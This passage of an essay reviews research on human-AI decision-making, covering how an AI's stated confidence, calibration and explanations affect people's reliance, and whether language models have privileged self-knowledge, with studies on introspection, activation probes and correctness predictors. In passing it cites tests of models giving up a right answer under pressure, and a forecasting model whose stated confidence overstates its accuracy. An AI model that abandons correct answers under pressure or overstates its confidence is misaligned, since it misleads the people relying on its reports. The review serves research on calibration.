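Relative skill mattered much more. People with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were the better of the two, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI only 69%.

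Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. But people who are right only 55% of the time about whether a review is fake can add little to the AI's answers, however well they judge when they are right. Even if they knew 10% of the answers for certain and guessed the rest, combining their answers perfectly with the AI's would raise accuracy only from the AI's 73% to about 76%.

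### When an AI's confidence can help

Suppose a woman gets 60% of a set of four-option questions right. An AI system gets 65% right overall, with 90% right on the half it is sure about and 40% on the rest. If she takes its answer when it is sure and keeps her own otherwise, she will get 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75% right. A system that is right 70% of the time but always equally sure would get her only to 70%, so she should prefer the less accurate system.

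This gain depends on the AI's confidence being informative and on the woman reading it correctly, since following the AI every time would leave her at 65%. The two also have to make errors on different questions. If she found the same questions hard as the AI did, and got 80% of the questions it was sure about right and 40% of the others, the same policy would again give 65%.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) derive this trade-off between accuracy and metacognitive sensitivity for confidence that varies continuously. In their model, a less accurate AI can be the better partner unless the person is only guessing. She should then always follow the AI, so only its accuracy matters. They tested the model with 110 people, who watched coloured dots for three seconds and judged which colour was most common. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence more clearly separated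 its right answers from its wrong ones.

### The confidence people attribute to AI

AI systems rarely tell users how sure they are, so users have to infer it. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on how they do this. In the first, 113 people looked for a faint striped patch in one of two noisy images, then watched another person and a robot do the same task. After each choice by the person or robot, participants rated how confident that agent seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both agents' choices and response times from the same human data, so the two behaved alike.

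People attributed more confidence to the agents' fast choices than to their slow ones, and more to right choices (average 55) than to wrong ones (45). When the patch was easier to see, they attributed more confidence to right choices but not to wrong ones. People's own confidence changes in the same way. Participants who judged their own answers well did not make finer judgements about the agents (r = −0.06). We might have expected a link if people use the same ability to judge themselves and others, but individual scores of this kind are often unreliable.

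People also thought the AI was more confident than the person. The table gives the average confidence they attributed to each in the five experiments that compared these ratings.

| Task | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Faint patch, human-like behaviour | 45.7 | 54.2 |
| Faint patch, fast and regular responses | 52.1 | 64.2 |
| The same, with the AI described as an algorithm | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Which country has more or fewer people | 59.1 | 63.2 |
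| Which emotion a face shows | 70.3 | 69.9 |

In the tasks with right and wrong answers, the difference shrank as people watched the agents but did not disappear. With emotions, there was no overall difference, though people attributed more confidence to whichever agent they watched second.

Colombatto and Fleming think that people expect AI to be accurate and infer that it must be confident. To test this, they showed people two algorithms, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%, and then made the algorithms equally accurate. People still attributed more confidence to the one that had done better (58.9 versus 55.1). Beliefs about accuracy therefore affect attributed confidence, but a 25-point difference in accuracy changed it by less than 4 points, whereas calling an agent a robot had changed it by 8.5. Either people believe that robots are far better than humans at this task, or something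 else also makes machines seem confident. Colombatto and Fleming suggest telling users how accurate a system is, but this might only reduce the illusion, not remove it.

In another of their experiments, people could change their answer when an adviser disagreed. Their odds of switching were about four times as high if they believed the adviser was an algorithm rather than a person, although the algorithm's advice was no more accurate. They must have followed the algorithm too often, the person too seldom, or both. But they did not rate the advisers' confidence, so they may have followed the algorithm simply because they thought it was accurate.

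### What readers can tell from an explanation

A language model's explanation could reveal how sure it is, much as hesitation does in a person. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), using GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old models. They measured a model's internal confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen answer or, for trivia questions, to the statement that its answer was true. Participants saw the question, the answer and an explanation, but not this probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

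The area under the type 2 ROC curve was about 0.75 for the models' internal confidence on multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on trivia, but only 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information that their explanations did not convey. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations, giving readers a long one, a short one, or only the answer with a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers responded strongly to the wording. They also trusted longer explanations more, but these did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the phrases without regard to the model's internal confidence.

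To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings for which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right from wrong answers better than with ordinary explanations. But no participant used a model that always matched its wording to its confidence. People who used such a model might do better still, because they could learn that its wording was reliable.

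### Learning to correct a biased number

If an AI states its confidence as a number, people can learn what the number means. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, told 200 people that an AI was judging which colour of dot was most common. The colours were actually equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue to whether the experimenters would count its answer as right. The AI was right half the time. On each of 50 trials, participants judged whether it was right and then learned whether it was. The table shows how often they judged correctly.

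| AI's stated confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | 62% | 86% |
| Shifted up | 55% | 87% |
| Shifted down | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that low confidence meant it was probably right | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for AI confidence that was consistently too high or too low. But 44% of those who used the reversed scale failed to learn it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. So an AI whose confidence is biased but informative can still be useful to someone who regularly finds out whether it was right.

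However, the experiment made learning unusually easy. An ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. If the AI's confidence had been only as informative as GPT-3.5's, with an area of 0.75, that figure would have been about 68% by the same kind of calculation, and people would have had far noisier feedback to learn from. The participants also had no useful opinion of their own about the dots, so the experiment shows how well people can interpret an AI's confidence but doesn't show how well they decide with it.

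### When people and AI make the same errors

Knowing that an AI is probably wrong does not help someone who has no better answer. Steyvers and colleagues also had participants answer the multiple-choice questions after reading the model's explanation. GPT-3.5 was right on 52% of these questions, and participants who used it were right on 51%. PaLM 2 was right on 47%, and participants who used it were right on 45%. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the explanation's wording to the model's internal confidence did not make participants' answers more accurate.

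People can also fail to benefit fully from an AI that knows much more than they do. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate (48.8%). The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that was true of these questions, people who always copied the AI would have gained another 26 points. When the AI disagreed with them, each extra point of confidence in their own answer lowered the odds that they would switch by about 42%, so misplaced confidence probably accounted for some of the shortfall.

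A person and an AI can do worse together than either does alone, even if both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of a doctor's cases are easy and half are hard. She is right on 80% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones, and her confidence matches these rates. An AI is right on 90% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones, but always reports 70% confidence. Each is right 70% of the time overall. If the doctor follows whoever is more confident, she will keep her own answers on the easy cases and take the AI's on the hard ones, so she will be right on (80 + 50) / 2 = 65% of cases.

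*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a general result of this kind, that no nontrivial fixed rule for combining calibrated confidences can guarantee that a team does at least as well as its worse member. It also discusses a remedy by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, who calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. The AI in the example would then report 90% on the first half of the cases and 50% on the second, and following whoever was surer would be right 75% of the time. This may explain why some studies found that ordinary calibration did not improve people's decisions.

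Many pairs of a person and an AI have nothing to gain from deciding together. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) analysed 4,000 pairings of a person and an AI model that had classified images, and reported that only about 30% did better than both members.

### People's own confidence drifts towards the AI's

To combine her judgement with an AI's, a person also needs to know how sure she is of her own. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI's confidence changes how sure people are of their own answers. They had 270 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, from details such as age and occupation. Each person answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. In the middle stage, people gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its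 confidence averaged about 80%. Without the AI, people were right about 64% of the time.

During the middle stage, people's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer afterwards. This happened whether the AI advised them, made the decision itself, or worked as an equal partner, with the more confident answer chosen. Of the 270 people, 201 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards it made most people's calibration worse.

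Human partners also match each other's confidence, but here the AI did not adjust in return. This evidence is weaker than that from Friedemann and colleagues' experiments, where each person worked with both a hesitant and a confident partner. Everyone in this experiment used the same AI, and nobody did the middle stage without it. Practice alone might have raised most people's confidence, and people who started with unusually high confidence would tend to report lower confidence the second time anyway. Giving half of the participants an AI with an average confidence of 60% would show whether the AI's confidence caused the change.

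People with worse calibration also made less accurate decisions with the AI. The correlation between calibration error and joint accuracy was −0.22 when the AI advised them and −0.43 when the more confident answer was chosen. This does not show that the drift reduced joint accuracy. Most participants were overconfident, so those who knew least would tend to have both the worst calibration and the lowest joint accuracy, even if the AI had never influenced their confidence.

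### Finding out who was right

Li and colleagues told half of their participants after each answer whether it was right, which weakened the drift. Such feedback may also help people and AI to decide better together. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had given participants this feedback. Without it, people and AI together did 0.17 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, and with it they did 0.12 better. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.69.

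The contrast was larger when people also saw the AI's explanations, at −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. This would make sense if people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to trust. But only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

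These experiments don't show whether a machine's stated confidence helps as much as another person's. An experimenter could show all participants the same answers and confidence ratings from a partner, tell half of them that the partner is a person and half that it is an AI, and compare each pair's accuracy with that of its better member. If people take "80% sure" to mean more certainty when it comes from a machine, they would probably follow the machine more often, including when they would do better to keep their own answer.

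## Whether coordination needs self-knowledge or only a reliable estimate

An AI system may produce the "80% sure" shown beside its answer itself, or a separate program may calculate the figure from the system's past results. If the two numbers are equally reliable, they are equally useful to a person deciding whether to follow the answer. Human partners might also do without self-reports if each could judge, without being told, how likely the other was to be right. The case that explicit metacognition helps people coordinate therefore depends partly on what people can report about themselves that their partners could not otherwise find out.

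### What counts as self-knowledge

For this comparison, an agent's report shows self-knowledge if it draws on information about the agent that an outside observer of its inputs and behaviour lacks. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar test, in which a system introspects if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's example, someone wakes up, looks at a thermometer that an experimenter used on him while he slept, and correctly reports a fever. This is not introspection, because anyone could have read the thermometer.

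Song and colleagues applied the test to a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Four models each wrote a sentence and then classified their own temperature as high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after an instruction to write a crazy sentence and "low" after an instruction to write a factual one, whatever the real setting. They classified their own temperature no more accurately than another model's.

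Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense requires inside information, but that the system must also represent its internal states *as* its own. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number inside it passed a threshold. Its report would depend on inside information, but the program would not have to represent anything about itself.

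### Choosing between two answers

Pooling doesn't require either of these conditions. Take the earlier pair whose members are each right 70% of the time and reach 80% by following whoever is surer. They agree and are right on 49% of questions, and disagree on 42%. If they pick the right person in a fraction *q* of their disagreements, their accuracy is

0.49 + 0.42*q*.

A coin toss gives *q* = 50%, and following the surer person gives about 74%. This calculation does not depend on who estimated each person's chance of being right, or how.

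Suppose an outsider rates the answers instead. Each person is 90% accurate on half of the questions and guesses on the other half, but the outsider puts a quarter of each half in the wrong group. The answers she rates highly are then right 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80% of the time, and the rest 60% of the time. If the pair follows whoever has the higher rating, its accuracy is

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75.

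The pair loses five points when it uses the outsider's ratings instead of its members' own reports. If she could sort the answers as well as the members can, the pair would lose nothing. She might even have an advantage, because she rates both people on one scale and has no reason to exaggerate for either.

But she has to know more than how hard each question is, because the two people in the example find different questions easy. If she gave both of them the same rating on every question, the pair would have to toss a coin whenever they disagreed, and would be back at 70% accuracy.

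### What an outsider may miss

The best reason to expect self-reports to be more accurate than an outsider's estimates is that people can have information about a single trial that the outsider lacks. For example, a woman watching dots drift across a screen may blink at the wrong moment. Someone beside her can see how hard the trial was, but may not notice that she missed it.

*Blind Insight* gives some evidence that people have self-knowledge. Its 33 participants chose no better than chance in the first three-quarters of the trials, yet in the last quarter their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones (p = 0.028). An outsider who knew only their record would have given every answer a 50% chance of being right. However, the sample is small, and an outsider who saw the same material might have picked up the same clues.

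An outsider who relies on someone's record also has no basis for an estimate when the task is new. Watching the person takes attention away from other work, since a helmsman who studies the lookout's face is not watching the water. But self-reports have drawbacks too. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* reports that people decide less accurately when they judge their confidence at the same time.

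Self-reports also make people answerable for errors in their estimates, which gives them a reason to judge themselves carefully. If somebody else supplied the estimate, that person would be answerable instead. A group therefore has a good reason to want self-reports even if people know no more about themselves than an observer could.

### Judging someone else's answers

*Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication* compared people's confidence in their own answers with an observer's guesses at that confidence. The analysis included 48 women, who worked in pairs of strangers. One woman, the agent, heard two tones, said which was higher, and rated her confidence from 1 to 4. The other watched her and guessed her rating. The table shows how well each set of ratings separated the agent's right answers from her wrong ones, measured by the area under the type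 2 ROC curve.

| Who gave the ratings | Area |
|---|---|
| The agent, working alone | 0.60 |
| An observer who heard the tones | 0.59 |
| An observer who did not hear the tones | 0.53 |
| The agent, watching a silent video of herself | 0.53 |

The researchers conclude that performing the task gave people no privileged access to their confidence, because observers who heard the tones did as well as agents working alone. But this comparison uses different trials for the observers and the agents. On the trials where the observer listened too, the agents' own ratings had an area of 0.62, slightly above the observers' 0.59. The difference between the tones also varied from 4 to 18 hertz. When it was large, an observer could guess that the agent was right without knowing anything about her. A fairer test would keep the difference constant, so that only information about the particular trial could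 help.

The observers may also have known more than their ratings show. The researchers asked them to rate how sure the agent felt, not whether she was right, so an observer who heard her make a confident mistake should have given a high rating.

Response times accounted for 42% of the link between the agent's confidence and the guesses of observers who heard the tones, and 49% for observers who did not. The share was only 29% for women watching videos of themselves, so they seem to have relied more on other cues. They still guessed no better than observers watching a stranger without sound. This is weak evidence against self-knowledge, because they watched the video at least a day later and had probably forgotten how most of the trials had felt.

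*Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance* (Filevich, Koß and Faivre, 2020) looked for a different advantage of doing the task oneself. Signals from making the response made people more confident without making their confidence more accurate. This conflicts with the earlier experiments in which people judged their own performance more accurately after responding than before.

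For coordination, the most important result is that observers did badly when they could not hear the tones. An observer who has heard them can give her own answer, which makes her a second member of the pair. But partners often gain most from each other when they have seen different things, as when only the lookout can see the rocks. The helmsman then has to judge the lookout by her manner, and manner revealed little in this experiment. He would learn much more from her own report of how sure she is, but that might be only because she saw the rocks, even if she has no special access to her own mind.

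### Language models judging themselves and one another

Researchers can give a second language model the same information as the first, which they can't do with people. In *Looking Inward* (2024), they trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another on a record of the first model's behaviour. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model predicted itself better, but describes the evidence on introspective access as mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that models predict one another better the more alike they are. Since a model is most like itself, it could have an advantage in predicting itself without observing its own processing.

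Later results still conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that a model trained on a second model's record predicted that second model's behaviour as well as the second model did itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict their behaviour more than explanations by other models did.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on behaviours such as giving up a right answer under pressure. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated only weakly with what they did (r = 0.24). Their answers about capable AI agents in general predicted their own behaviour at least as well (r = 0.28).

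Pooling requires a model to be good at recognising when it is right, which it might be even if it is poor at predicting its behaviour. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answered about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well.

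The area under the curve is more informative. Llama scored 0.747 and Qwen 0.753 when predicting Llama's success. Qwen was somewhat better than Llama at predicting Qwen's success (0.763 against 0.732). Xiao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction across the other models they tested.

When the predictors could see the answers, stronger models did better. Without special training, Gemma3-4B judged its own answers with an area under the curve of 0.59, while Qwen3-8B reached 0.82 on the same answers. But a model that spots errors because it knows the right answers could answer the questions itself, like the observer who heard the tones.

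Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the questions, answers and results of eight models together. The table compares this predictor with the models' own confidence, measured as the probability they gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct.

| Whose answers | Area for own confidence | Area for the shared predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training on its own record | 0.84 | 0.87 |
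| Qwen3-32B, not one of the eight | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The predictor had no record of Qwen3-32B but still did slightly better than that model's own confidence. It had more trouble with a new kind of question, missing the true accuracy on a trivia set by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for a predictor trained on trivia. Recalibrating it with 5% of the new set reduced the error to 3.1 points. Even before recalibration, it separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the trivia predictor did. A pair can often choose the better answer if the ratings are in the right order, so lacking a track record may matter less for choosing between partners than for knowing how far to trust the result.

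Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, came closer to the situation of a pair. They asked 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer various questions. When one model said yes and another said no, their answers were almost no help in predicting which was more likely to succeed, once Moran and Whiting had adjusted for differences in overall accuracy. On factual questions, the models mostly agreed on which were hard, much as people's confidence in Koriat's studies followed the consensus.

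Yes-or-no answers are a crude measure, and models might judge an answer more accurately after giving it than before trying. In mathematics, some models began solving the problem when asked whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because a model that does this doesn't need any. A group could still use the resulting estimates if it had enough computing power to produce them.

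### Reading a model's activations

As a language model processes text, it computes numbers called activations. Researchers can fit a simple formula, called a probe, that uses these numbers to predict whether the model's answer will be right. The probe's estimate falls between self-knowledge and an external estimate because it uses information from inside the model that an observer of its inputs and behaviour lacks. But the model does not report that information, and may be unable to.

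Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether this inside information is private. They gave three small models the same questions and fitted probes to predict each model's success, using either its own activations or another model's. Across all the questions, using a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a sign that one would succeed usually applied to the other.

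Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had a small but consistent advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and perfect prediction. They had no advantage in mathematics, possibly because success there depends more on the problem, while recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored.

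These are the questions on which a pair needs help. The advantage may be somewhat exaggerated, because any sign in the other model's activations that it will succeed is misleading when only one of the two can be right. A third model that hadn't answered the questions would be a fairer comparison. The signal is also weak. Even at each model's most informative layer, Ashuach and colleagues' figures imply areas of only about 0.53 to 0.59 for a model's own activations. Suppose two equally good models differ in correctness on 20% of questions, and each has an independent signal with an area of 0.55. I roughly calculate that using both signals to choose between the models would raise accuracy by about one percentage point.

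In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in a model's reasoning also separated its right answers from its wrong answers to the same question. They added little to predicting which questions it would get right once the analysis included the questions' difficulty. A rating based on the question alone would be the same for both attempts, so the difference between attempts resembles the lapse of attention that someone sitting beside the woman cannot see.

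A model may contain useful information that its stated confidence does not convey. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. The probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activation. When they altered the activations to match stated confidence to the first probe's predictions, calibration improved by a factor of four to seven. However, how often a model gets a question right depends largely on the question, so this result alone does not show that the information was private.

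Probes also outperformed reports or outputs in other kinds of task. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a model that forecasts events. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. Across all its forecasts, a probe was off by about half as much on average as the model's stated confidence. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tested models on multi-step tasks, and estimates from activations beat estimates from observable outputs in all nine combinations of model and task.

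A model's stated confidence depends at least partly on what happens inside it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) altered or blocked activations at different points and found that models gather information about an answer while producing it, store it just after the answer, and retrieve it when asked for their confidence. The stored information explained differences in stated confidence that word probabilities did not. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes stated confidence as an incomplete readout of a richer internal state. Better training might therefore let models report more of what a probe can already extract.

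### When the report has to come from oneself

Early humans had no probes or records of thousands of answers, but they could watch one another and remember who was usually right. Knowing who was usually right would not help the pair in the example, because both are equally accurate. They need to know who is right this time, and neither can learn much about that by watching the other without having the same evidence. A lookout's report of her confidence could therefore have been valuable, as the coordination hypothesis requires.

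Coordination would favour reliable reports of confidence, however people arrived at them. A lookout could work out her confidence from what she saw and how quickly she reached a decision, much as an observer with the same view would. Carruthers's account and Fleming and Daw's model both allow for this. So even if explicit metacognition evolved for coordination, people need not have evolved any special access to their own minds. Finding such access would not favour the coordination explanation over one based on self-control, because the access would also help a person acting alone.

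Developers can replace or correct the confidence reports of AI systems in a group with external estimates if they have enough questions with known answers. Probes also require access to activations, which companies often withhold from outside users. Without such estimates, the group has to rely on what its members say. To measure how much this worsens the group's decisions, researchers could settle the same disagreements between models using stated confidence, probes and an outside predictor, and compare the results. They would have to exclude any predictor that could do better by answering the questions itself.

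None of these results is evidence for or against a system being conscious. A simple formula can predict a model's errors without being aware of anything, and people who misjudge themselves are still conscious. Explicit metacognition in Shea and colleagues' sense is conscious, so a language model that states well-founded confidence could help a group in the way they describe without having explicit metacognition.
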